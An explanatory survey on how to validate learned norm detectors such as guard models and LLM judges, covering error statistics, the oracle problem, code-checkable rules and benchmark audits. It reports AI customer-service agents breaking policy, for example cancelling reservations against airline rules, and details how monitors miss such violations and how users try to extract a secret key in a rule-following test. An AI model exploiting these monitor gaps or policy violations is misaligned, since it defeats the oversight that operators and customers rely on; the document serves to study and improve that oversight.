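# Validating learned norm detectors when no program can check the norm

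## What is a learned norm detector, and what would it mean to validate one?

A learned norm detector is a machine-learning model that classifies whether a text, an action or a record of actions violates a norm. Companies use these models to block dangerous chatbot replies before they reach users, online platforms use them to pick out posts for removal, and researchers use them to count how often an AI system misbehaves. The norm can be a written policy or implicit in examples of conduct that people accepted or rejected.

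Validating a detector means finding out how often its verdicts are wrong, and in which direction. This is fairly easy for a norm like "the reply must not contain a phone number", because a short program can produce the right answers to compare with. No program can do that for "harmful", "deceptive" or "adequately disclosed". People most want learned detectors for norms like these, since few would bother to train one if a program could do the checking.

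Detectors come in three main designs. One is the *guard model*, which is trained specifically to flag unsafe inputs or outputs of a large language model (LLM). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba. One of their norms forbids content that advocates, directly encourages or details methods for suicide or self-harm. The training set held more than 1.19 million examples, and other Qwen models supplied provisional labels by vote for those that people had not annotated.

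An *LLM judge* is a general LLM that gets a rule or rubric in its prompt and is asked for a verdict. It needs no special training. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) had LLM judges review simulated customer service conversations. One norm was that the AI agent must not cancel a reservation against the airline's policy. In one episode the agent broke this norm, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

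With a *learned constraint model*, nobody needs to write the norm down. Suppose a delivery robot learns from recordings of human couriers, who always walk around the flower beds even though the straight line is shorter. A learning algorithm compares their routes with the routes that speed alone would favour, and attributes the difference to a constraint that flower beds are off limits. The resulting function can classify new routes as permitted or forbidden. It may be wrong about the norm itself if the couriers avoided the beds only to keep their shoes clean.

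The distinction between guard models and judges is not sharp. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4 by default applies the harm categories it was trained on, whereas Shieldstral, a newer guard model, is given the operator's own policy at the time of use.

### Ten thousand conversations

The terms for a detector's errors are easiest to learn from an example where the truth is known. Suppose a company runs a guard model over 10,000 conversations between its chatbot and its customers. The norm is that the chatbot must not give harmful advice, and 200 of the conversations violate it.

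| | Violates the norm | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are real violations, here 2%. *Sensitivity* is the share of real violations that the detector flags, here 160 of 200, or 0.80. *Specificity* is the share of compliant cases that it does not flag, here 9,310 of 9,800, or 0.95. *Precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real violations, is only 160 of 650, or about 25%, even though sensitivity and specificity look respectable. About three out of four flags are false alarms because there are so many compliant cases that the 5% wrongly flagged, 490 cases, outnumber the 160 violations caught.

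Raw agreement with the truth is (160 + 9,310) / 10,000, or 94.7%. That sounds excellent until one notices that a detector which never flagged anything would agree with the truth 98% of the time. Two other statistics guard against this. The first, *J*, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0.75 here, against 0 for the detector that never flags and 1 for a perfect one. *Kappa* takes the observed agreement and subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

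κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Expected agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each flagged cases at random at its own rate. The detector flags 6.5% of cases and 2% should be flagged, so expected agreement is 0.065 × 0.02 + 0.935 × 0.98 = 0.9176. Kappa is then (0.947 − 0.9176) / (1 − 0.9176), or about 0.36.

On a test set in which half of the conversations are violations, the same detector has the same sensitivity, specificity and J, but its precision rises to 94%, raw agreement falls to 87.5%, and kappa doubles to 0.75. Only the mix of cases causes these changes. This matters because many benchmarks have roughly this mix and most deployments do not.

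### How current detectors score

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) put about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks into one format, half of them harmful. It then ran general-purpose LLMs and dedicated guard models on the same items. The general-purpose models were prompted for a verdict, which makes them LLM judges in the sense above. The table gives sensitivity, specificity and J, calculated from some of the reported error rates. The guard models' rows leave out one benchmark, a set of everyday moral judgments that these models weren't built to make.

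| Detector | Type | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 92.3% | 15.2% | 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-7B | LLM judge | 45.9% | 90.2% | 0.36 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | LLM judge | 80.6% | 90.3% | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | guard model | 65.5% | 95.2% | 0.61 |
| WildGuard 7B | guard model | 89.1% | 86.9% | 0.76 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | guard model | 49.8% | 96.2% | 0.46 |
| Aegis 7B | guard model | 83.3% | 81.3% | 0.65 |

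The two extremes are both general-purpose models. Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of benign content, and OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful content. Both are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their results are weak evidence of what the best judges can do. But the guard models differ widely too. ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard does best, with a J close to that of the invented detector above, though its training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks, as did Aegis's.

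In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses, the ShieldGemma family has far more false alarms than misses, so it can't simply be called lenient. Different versions of the model may explain some of the reversal, but the direction of a detector's errors also depends on what the test set counts as harmful, which varies between test sets. Qwen3Guard shows this within a single model. It has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy, and users can count that verdict as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives scores in F1, a kind of average of precision and sensitivity. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on one benchmark of prompts, but 68.8 and 81.3 on another. The report's headline average of 90.0 uses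 the better mode for each benchmark, but nobody can tell which mode is better for a stream of conversations without labels.

The labels also need checking. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guard models on 79,331 items. About 85% of the items got their labels from another classifier, with toxicity scores above 0.5 counted as "unsafe". Raising that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of unsafe items from 90.6% to 24.5% and the top-ranked model's precision from 0.97 to 0.34, even though the model's verdicts stayed the same. In the part of the data that people had annotated, the five best models caught between 86% and 95% of violations, but that part contains no safe items, so it cannot be used to measure specificity.

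For this reason, it helps to reserve the term *reference label* for whatever label a detector is scored against, correct or not. Hu checked the reference labels in *Safety-Flag* by having two recent LLMs relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On five of these, both LLMs agreed closely with the reference labels, with kappas of 0.84 or more. On the sixth, Aegis, the kappas were only 0.68 and 0.61, while the two LLMs agreed with each other at 0.91. The reference labels may be wrong there, or the two LLMs may share a mistake. The sample is small, but relabeling even a thousand items this way would not settle which explanation is right.

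### Reliability and construct validity

A measurement is *reliable* if it gives the same result when repeated. It has *construct validity* if it tracks the thing it is said to measure. The company could run its guard model on the 10,000 conversations twice and get the same 650 flags both times. If those flags marked every conversation containing the word "kill", including the ones about video games, the detector would be reliable but would lack construct validity, because it would be detecting a word rather than violations of the norm.

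Im found a gap of this kind in LLM judges. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time when shown the same episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with a known correct one, on only 56.2% of episodes. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up, and a judge built on a stronger model passed 6. When also given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but lost specificity, failing most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly.

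Even reliability depends on what counts as repeating the test. Hu found that the models' error rates hardly changed between random seeds. But when the letters of the two answer options were swapped, the share of acceptable actions that OLMo-2-7B flagged on the moral-judgment benchmark rose from 3% to 73%.

Test sets can lack construct validity too. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) audited benchmarks for judging whether a request is safe in the situation a picture shows. On one of them, a rule that checks only whether the image's longer side exceeds 640 pixels gets 82.3% of the labels right, so a detector could score well on that benchmark without measuring safety.

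### The oracle problem

Software engineers have worked on a version of this difficulty since the 1970s. A tester needs some way to tell whether a program's output is correct for a given input. This is trivial if the program squares numbers, but much real software has no full specification, so someone has to look at the output and decide. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), call any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. They collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012, of which only 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle is available.

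Their definitions carry over to norm detectors quite directly. They assume a "ground truth" oracle G, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know outside trivial cases. A practical oracle D is *sound* if G accepts everything D accepts, and *complete* if D accepts everything G accepts. If an unflagged conversation counts as accepted, the company's detector would be sound if all 9,350 unflagged conversations complied with the norm (a sensitivity of 1), and complete if it flagged none of the 9,800 compliant conversations (a specificity of 1). It is neither, because it missed 40 violations and flagged 490 compliant conversations.

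The company uses its detector as an oracle for the chatbot, so it needs a second oracle to validate the detector. Barr and colleagues say that humans are the final source when no automatic oracle is available. They add that one could, philosophically, regard human oracles as correct by definition, which would make correctness a subjective human assessment. How much human labels can establish depends on whether one accepts this. If "offensive" simply means that a certain group of people takes offence, then asking those people is enough to establish whether something is offensive. But whether something is harmful is partly a matter of fact, which raters can get wrong. For example, a whole panel could agree that a dose of a drug is safe when it is dangerous.

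### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards, which helps identify the norms most affected by the missing oracle. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards more work to apply. Kaplow treats this distinction as separate from how simple or complex a law is. A forty-page policy can still be a rule, and "be honest" can be a standard.

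Even rules have unclear cases. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor count. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general language *open texture*. He argued that whoever decides the toy-car case makes a choice that the rule left open, because its makers never thought about toy cars. Standards leave a much larger range of cases unsettled. If a law requires an industry to charge a "fair rate", everyone can see that some rates are too high or too low, but Hart argued that in the broad middle there is no uniquely correct answer, only a reasonable compromise between interests.

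Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a famous 1958 debate, thought that even the plain cases were less clear than they seemed. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, retells his counterexample, in which some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for. Both a program and a detector that had learned the word "vehicle" perfectly would flag the memorial.

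For validation, this means an answer can be missing for two reasons. Sometimes it exists but nobody has looked it up, as with a phone number in an unread conversation, and better tools or more labour will supply it. In other cases, if Hart is right, no answer exists until someone with the authority to decide does so, and a detector that disagrees with one reasonable rater may not be wrong. Benchmarks often avoid such cases. Hu, for example, used ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups that people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5, but left out the items rated 3. The remaining labels are clean, but error rates measured on them will probably be too low for a detector that must also judge the middle cases.

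### The example without the truth

Suppose now that the company has its 10,000 conversations and its 650 flags, and nothing else. Most of the numbers above disappear.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Computable without the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 6.5% | Yes |
| Reliability | not specified | Yes, by running the detector again |
| Agreement or kappa with a second labeller | not specified | Yes, but only as agreement with that labeller |
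| Prevalence | 2% | No |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | No |
| Specificity | 0.95 | No |
| Precision | 25% | No |
| J | 0.75 | No |
| Agreement with the truth | 94.7% | No |
| Kappa against the truth | 0.36 | No |

The share of flagged cases does constrain the rest a little, through one equation:

share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

In the example, 0.065 = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05. This is one equation with three unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity), so other combinations give the same flag rate. A perfect detector would also flag 6.5% of the conversations if 6.5% of them were violations. A detector with a specificity of 0.935 would do the same if there were no violations, and a random number generator set to 6.5% would do so at any prevalence. The company could not distinguish these cases by collecting more unlabelled data of the same kind.

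It therefore needs a *proxy oracle*, a substitute for the missing one, and there are four kinds. The company can use *human labels* from people paid to read conversations. It can write *constructed cases*, such as a conversation with harmful advice deliberately inserted, so that the right verdict is known from how the case was made. It can compare the detector with *other models*, though they may make the same mistakes. Or it can wait for *later events*, such as appeals from customers whose conversations the detector wrongly cut off. Appeals can expose some of the 490 false alarms but are unlikely to reveal the 40 misses, because a customer who received harmful advice without interruption has no decision to appeal.

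## Which norms can code check, and how good are the checks?

A *programmatic check* is an oracle written in code. It reads recorded facts, such as a timestamp or the text of a reply, and returns a verdict without interpreting anything. Where such a check exists, the company with the 10,000 conversations can use it to label as many cases as it wants, so it needs no substitute for the true labels.

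Code can check only part of many rules. Suppose a financial firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Rhodes (2026) points out in *Not Self-Decidable* that checking the deadline takes only arithmetic on two timestamps, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. A program given the whole rule would clear every disclosure that mentions any conflict. Rhodes calls each separate condition in a rule a *predicate*, and the same rule can contain both checkable predicates and judgment predicates. Whether code can check a predicate has little to do with difficulty, since some checkable predicates are tedious to check and some judgment predicates are obvious to anyone who reads the case.

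### Building a test bed from checkable rules

One way to get checkable norms is to invent them. In *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced RuLES, a set of 14 role-playing scenarios with 19 rules in total. In one scenario, the language model holds a secret key and must not repeat it, while users ask for it outright, disguise the request or say that the rules have changed. The researchers designed the scenarios so that a few lines of code, using string comparison and simple text patterns, could check whether a reply broke a rule.

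Even for norms that code can check, the check can give the wrong result. For prohibitions, it looks for an exact match, so if the password is "Open Sesame", a reply containing "open sesame" passes, although anyone reading it would learn the password. A detector that correctly flagged this reply would be marked wrong because it disagreed with the reference label.

Models that learn constraints from behaviour need a different test bed. Human drivers keep to an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap that depend on traffic, weather and social norms, but nobody knows the exact constraints, so recordings of real drivers cannot show whether a learned constraint is correct. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore used simulated environments with known constraints, such as a line that a robot must not cross. They trained an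 agent to collect as much reward as it could without violating the constraint, then recorded its runs and used the known constraint to identify any that broke it. An algorithm that saw only the recordings had to infer the constraint.

The benchmark scores a learned constraint indirectly, by training a new agent under it and measuring how often that agent violates the true constraint and how much reward it collects before doing so. A learned constraint could therefore score well despite being badly wrong about situations the new agent never enters. The algorithms are also given the reward function, which is rarely available in real applications. They need it because different combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same behaviour. They then search for the smallest set of constraints that explains what the reward function doesn't. Nobody could give the delivery robot's designers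 such a complete account of what human couriers care about, which includes keeping their shoes clean.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) started instead from rules that people had written for their own purposes. Their benchmark in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, SWE-CC, tests whether AI coding agents follow the contribution rules of 12 open-source software projects. A language model extracted 1,759 individual rules from the projects' documentation and kept 989. To keep a rule, the model had to name the evidence a check would examine and describe what failure would look like, without needing a word such as "reasonably" or "appropriate". The 770 excluded rules also include duties of project maintainers and rules about things that a test run never produces, so 770 is not the number of rules that need judgment.

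Another 166 rules were recommendations ("should" rather than "must"), and the researchers chose not to write checkers for them. The remaining 823 all became checkers. This success rate reflects how strict the filter was, and is weak evidence of how much of a typical rulebook code can check.

Each checker first selects the items the rule applies to, such as every commit (a saved change to the code, with a message describing it), and then tests each one. Most checkers (684) read only the final files or messages, 66 compare the state before and after the change, and 73 read the record of what the agent did. Checking a rule like "run the test suite before committing" requires that record, because two agents could submit identical code even if only one of them had run the tests.

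Only 294 of the 823 checkers test their rule exactly, such as a limit of 71 characters on the first line of a commit message. The other 529 look for a visible sign that the rule was followed. For example, the web framework Django requires commit messages to be in the past tense. The checker accepts a message if its leading verb ends in "-ed" or is in a list of 118 irregular forms, and it agreed with a human reading on 3,647 of 3,661 commits. Other checks are looser. The machine-learning library scikit-learn requires contributors to list deprecated functions in its reference documentation, but the checker looks only for an edit to that list, so a change that adds the wrong name would pass.

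Two software engineers audited 150 of the checkers. They agreed on 94% of verdicts (kappa 0.72) and, after weighting for project size, accepted 87.2%. So roughly one checker in eight misstates its rule, most often by applying it to cases the rule does not cover. The researchers left the rejected checkers in the released benchmark, so a detector that understood every rule would still disagree with some of the labels. The number of disagreements would depend on how often the faulty checkers apply. The audit covered only rules that had become checkers, so it could not reveal checkable rules that the model had wrongly left out.

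Some of a software project's norms are not written in any document. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer them from the code. For instance, in the template library Jinja, functions that pick one element from a list return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty, but functions that add up or join a list do not. A search for the word "undefined" cannot establish this convention, so a language model has to read each function. In a sample of the norms that their tool acquired, 86% were right. A program built to check one of the incorrect norms would reliably enforce a norm that the project does not have.

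### How much code leaves out

Software projects are an easy case, since programmers are used to stating conventions explicitly. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, wrote 38 research briefs containing 234 hard constraints and tested whether language models still respected them after several rounds of revising a proposal. Kruthof worded every constraint to be checkable against the proposal's text, but only 104 of the 234 (44%) included a number that a program could test, and for 14 of those the program tests only one clause of the constraint. The other 130 require someone to interpret the study design. A simple search can't reliably check even a ban on a particular term, because the proposal may mention the term only to promise not to use it.

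The programs and human raters agreed on 94.2% of 172 cases, but with a kappa of only 0.16. A larger comparison shows the reason more clearly. The programs and LLM judges agreed on 96.3% of 2,981 cases, also with a kappa of 0.16, and the programs flagged 0.5% of these cases while the judges flagged 3.9%. At those rates, chance alone would produce about 95.6% agreement (0.005 × 0.039 + 0.995 × 0.961), which is nearly all of the observed agreement. The percentages imply that the judges flagged more than a hundred cases and that the programs flagged only about ten of those.

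Because kappa is low, the 94.2% agreement is very weak evidence that the programs catch violations. The low kappa does not show that the programs were wrong, however. The judges could call a constraint "stretched" as well as violated, and kappa rises to 0.37 when only outright violations count. The human raters also disagreed with each other on the checkable constraints, with an average kappa of 0.46.

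Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured what code leaves out on a much larger scale, though for preferences rather than rules. They collected 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a paper wins a prize or whether a software project accepts a change. For each task they compared three predictors:

- The first sees only the results of programs, such as the number of failing tests that a code change repairs.
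- The second also sees scores that a language model assigned using written criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with appropriate baselines.
- The third is a language model trained on the texts and outcomes themselves, so it can also pick up qualities that nobody put into words, such as an elegant presentation.

In all seven domains, programs and written criteria together captured more of the predictable preference than programs alone, and training on the texts captured more still. This held even in mathematics and software engineering, where people often assume that a program can check everything that matters. The researchers estimate that programs and written criteria together capture at least 85% of the predictable preference in software engineering, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Tasks where less could be put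 into words also tended to be those where less could be put into code (a correlation of 0.63).

The gaps remained after the researchers tried to account for good criteria they might have missed, using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they never caught. They also tried to remove irrelevant features of the texts, but it is harder to rule out that the trained model exploits one. Preferences for good work may also be harder to state than prohibitions. But if norms like "deceptive" have a similar unstated part, an LLM judge that follows only the written policy will miss it, while a detector trained on examples might learn it without anyone being able to say what it has learned.

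### Asking models where the line runs

Someone has to sort the norms before writing any checks, and Dang and colleagues used a language model for this. Rhodes tested how well models do the sorting by having four of them (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) label each of 832 predicates as checkable or as requiring judgment. The test used several versions of the instructions and of the predicates, and took about 22,000 model calls.

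Pairs of models agreed closely on clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92–0.99. These cases came from one benchmark of verifiable instructions and one of open-ended questions. On 231 predicates from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers, kappa fell to 0.20–0.50.

Determining which model was wrong requires reference labels, and for the regulatory text those labels themselves come from a language model. Rhodes also used 73 rules from a deployed AI agent that handles credit, and took their labels from a field in the rule set that records how to grade each rule. The table shows the errors against these labels, calculated in part from the reported precision and coverage.

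| Model | Regulatory text: judgment predicates called checkable | Regulatory text: checkable predicates called judgment | Agent rules: judgment predicates called checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

GPT-4o is the most cautious model about calling regulations checkable by code and the least cautious about agent rules. Rhodes attributes this to the way agent rules name database fields such as "customer_consent_logged", which makes them look mechanical. A program can look up that field, but the agent fills it in, so the program would check only whether the agent claims to have consent. Wrongly calling a norm checkable is the more dangerous error, because nobody reviews a norm once a program appears to have settled it, whereas the opposite error only wastes a call to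 a judge.

Agreement between the models collapses on regulatory text, but their disagreement is less chaotic than it looks from the kappas. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 predicates checkable, and Llama called 145 checkable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. This pair has the lowest kappa, 0.20, but the two models seem to rank the predicates similarly and use different thresholds. Four of the six pairs reach at least 78% of the highest kappa possible given how often each model calls a predicate checkable. This doesn't help much in choosing a model, because GPT-4o is stricter than Llama on regulatory text but more lenient on the agent rules.

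Because the answer key came from a model, Rhodes also had one person sort 53 FINRA rules without seeing any model's answers. Agreement between the models was again low (kappa 0.34–0.48), but they no longer had opposite biases, and all four erred towards judgment. Rhodes suggests that this is because the person sorted whole rules, which code can seldom settle, whereas the main experiment used single predicates. That may be right, but the evidence for opposite biases on regulatory text still depends on labels assigned by a model.

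Vague instructions may explain some of the disagreement. When Rhodes tried a longer version with a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the share of AI Act predicates on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. But on the 71 regulatory predicates where the models all agreed under the new instructions, they were right 57.7% of the time, while answering "checkable" every time would have scored 74.6%. With eight different, equally correct examples, accuracy was 75.9%. If the answer key is right, the models learned to agree without learning much about which predicates are checkable. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 are old by late 2026, so newer models may do better.

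### COVER and the intervention test

Rhodes's remedy is a two-stage procedure called COVER ("corroborate-then-verify"). In the first stage, a predicate becomes a candidate for automation if all four models classify it as checkable. On regulatory text, 97% of these candidates were checkable according to the answer key, but they included only a fifth of all checkable predicates. On the agent rules, where the models make the same mistake, 83% of candidates were checkable.

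In the second stage, a model writes the check that the predicate seems to call for: a list of facts to read from the record and a rule in code that combines them. COVER then tests the check itself, an approach that Rhodes adopted after agreement with a reference judge had failed as a test. The check must satisfy four conditions:

1. It does more than hand the whole question back as a single fact for a model to fill in.
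2. It reads only fields that the agent cannot write.
3. Changing one of the facts can change the verdict.
4. The verdict stays the same when neutral wording is wrapped around the record.

The third condition is the intervention in the strict sense. If a check on a payment limit gives the same verdict whatever amount we put in the record, it is not testing the limit.

On the agent rules, using 36 invented records, the second stage admitted 20 predicates, of which 3 needed judgment. Unanimity alone had admitted 41, of which 7 needed judgment. Precision was therefore 85.0% with the second stage and 82.9% with unanimity alone, while 67.1% of all the agent predicates were checkable. Most of the reduction in errors came from admitting about half as many predicates, and with numbers this small the difference in precision could easily be luck.

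One of the facts in these checks was whether the agent had given advice on restructuring a debt. A model filled in this fact the same way every time, so the check looked stable, but deciding what counts as advice was the whole judgment. Another check covered only one of the three clauses in its obligation. Rhodes accepts that none of the four conditions can establish that a check covers everything its norm requires, and that testing for this would require bringing back a judge.

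### Precise norms that no code can certify

Norms that use words like "material" and "advice" are hard to check with code because those words call for interpretation, but some perfectly precise norms are beyond code too. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper who reads a program and must decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe. A program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, so certifying that this program never opens the safe would amount to proving the conjecture.

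Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules backed by finite, machine-checkable evidence can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. Violations are easier to confirm, because one can run the program and observe it taking a forbidden action. However, if the norm is that a program must eventually answer every request, violations cannot be confirmed either, since a program that has not answered yet may still do so. A time limit makes all of these norms checkable, but in the worst case the checker must run the program for nearly the whole limit.

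The theorem matters less for most norm detectors than it may seem to, because it concerns predictions about everything a program might ever do. Pérez-Acle's simulations also suggest that randomly generated programs rarely cause the difficulty. A detector that reviews a finished conversation examines only a finite record. Checking whether the safe was opened in that record is trivial, but judging whether a reply was deceptive remains hard however short the conversation.

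### When the check is wrong

Even when a norm is precise and computable, the code that checks it can be wrong. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether AI systems apply written policies, and found errors in the reference answers, the programs and the scoring.

Xiao and Cai's most instructive case comes from DeonticBench, which supplies statutes, case facts and reference programs. Alice is a taxpayer and her father Bob is her dependent. The law allows a $2,000 exemption for each of them, so the correct total is $4,000. The reference program also gets $4,000, but it counts Bob twice, because it can prove in two ways that he is a dependent, and it leaves Alice out. The two errors cancel, so the program passes any test that compares only final answers. If Bob were not a dependent, the same logic would give Alice no exemption.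 When Xiao and Cai removed only the double counting, the exemption fell to $2,000 and the tax came out wrong.

Other errors did change the verdicts. In the tax part of the RuleArena benchmark, the form requires a negative result on one line to be replaced with zero. The reference program omitted this step, so in one case it gave a refund of $387 when the correct answer was a payment of $703. Restoring the step changed 27 of 300 reference answers. In another benchmark, an office task allowed at most one hour between consecutive appointments, but the checker allowed 24 hours. The largest effect came from a scorer that deleted decimal points, turning an answer of $259,487.13 into nearly $26 million. Correcting it raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

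PolicyGuardBench is closest to the subject here because its task is the same as a norm detector's. Given a policy and a summary of what an agent did, the detector must decide whether the agent violated the policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. Because of such conflicts, any detector that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least 61 of 11,545 cases (about 0.5%) wrong in one version of the test set. This figure counts only contradictions, so it misses labels that are consistently wrong. Xiao and Cai chose their benchmarks and many of their cases deliberately, so their findings show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

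A check can also be correct but leave out part of the policy. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a system that turns a written policy into rules that block an agent's forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised refund. In tests on simulated customer service, the system compiled ten rules for an airline and five for a shop. Scoring the system with its own rules would have been circular, so they counted the violations that got through with a separate, hand-written checker with 16 and eventually 11 rules. Of the shop agent's 40 remaining violations, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiled rules did not encode. One governs where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the same item.

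Yu and colleagues used an LLM judge to review 160 of the agents' actions and found that the hand-written checker had missed some violations of the same two clauses. After they added two rules to the checker, the shop agent's measured violation rate under the blocking system rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, even though the agent's behavior had not changed.

The judge and the checker agreed on only 51.6% of the actions when the judge saw just the clauses that the checker encodes. The researchers reviewed the 77 disagreements and found from the transcripts that the judge was wrong in 30 and the checker in 3. One stayed unresolved, and the other 43 depended on how the policy is read. In 24 of these, the question was whether a customer who says "yes" to several announced changes has confirmed all of them or only the first. The unprotected airline agent violated the policy in 66.3% of its changes on the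 strict reading and 36.8% on the lenient one. Someone has to choose a reading before a program can check it, though a program can apply either one without error.

The remaining 19 concerned a requirement that the agent list the details of an action before the customer confirms it. The checker omits this requirement because, according to Yu and colleagues, no program can check it. When given the full policy, the judge flagged another 14 actions under clauses that the checker does not cover, for example for failing to recalculate a price. With the blocking system in place, the airline agent's violation rate was 2.6%, but that rate covers only the 16 clauses written as code.

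## Does accuracy on rules that code can check carry over to norms it cannot?

When code can check part of a policy, it is natural to test a detector on that part and then trust it with the rest. Suppose a company's chatbot must not give out phone numbers or harmful advice. On the phone-number rule, the detector's verdicts match a program's in 98% of conversations, so the company also relies on the detector for harmful advice, where there is nothing to compare its verdicts with.

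This *carry-over inference* needs a premise that people seldom state, namely that the detector errs about as often on norms without a checker as on norms with one. At least four things have to hold for that:

1. The detector has the information it needs in both settings. A phone number is visible in the reply, but whether advice about a drug is harmful may depend on what else the customer is taking.
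2. The norms are about equally difficult to apply.
3. Violations are about equally common, since raw agreement and precision depend on prevalence.
4. The errors are of the same kind. A detector that misses oddly formatted phone numbers is too lenient. If it is too strict about advice, making it stricter across the board will fix one problem and worsen the other.

### The same episodes, scored four ways

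Im's study of customer service agents comes closest to a direct test, because people labelled the same episodes on questions that code can largely settle and on one that it can't. The episodes come from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. Im ran 90 tasks with two agent models, four configurations of safeguards and three repetitions, which makes 2,160 episodes. Four evaluators scored each of them:

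- *Native scoring*, the benchmark's own code, compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- An LLM judge, gpt-4.1-mini, reads the transcript but gets neither the answer key nor the company's policy.
- A second judge uses the same model and also gets the policy.
- The *boundary evaluator*, a simple rule in code, compares two facts: whether the answer key calls for any change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

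The evaluators disagree about the earlier episode in which the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy. Native scoring fails it because the database no longer matches the answer key. The boundary evaluator also fails it, because the key specifies no change and the agent made one. The judge passes it, presumably because the customer got what they asked for.

The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the episodes that native scoring passed. With native scoring as the reference, the judge had a sensitivity of about 8%, a specificity of 98.5% and a Youden's J of 0.06. It agreed with native scoring on 56.2% of episodes, barely better than the 53.4% it would have got by passing every episode.

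The boundary evaluator caught all 11 confirmed forbidden changes, almost all of which the judges had missed. But the way these 11 were selected favored the evaluator, because an episode counted only if the agent had made a change that the answer key did not call for, which is what the evaluator tests. It caught 24 of the 53 episodes in which annotators found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. Most of the 29 it missed involved a change that the task required but that the agent made with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

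A deployed service also has no answer key. Im suggests that a company could specify for each type of request whether a change should follow. But whether an airline should carry out a cancellation depends on things like the fare and the timing, so someone would have to apply the policy to each request before using the simple rule.

Two annotators labelled 120 of the 2,160 episodes on three questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change data or leave it unchanged. The table shows how often each evaluator matched their final labels, weighted to represent all the episodes. The judges in the table read full transcripts, whereas the main experiment shortened long ones.

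| Evaluator | Request | Policy | Data change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 68.0% | 58.1% |
| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 67.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 59.9% | 67.3% |
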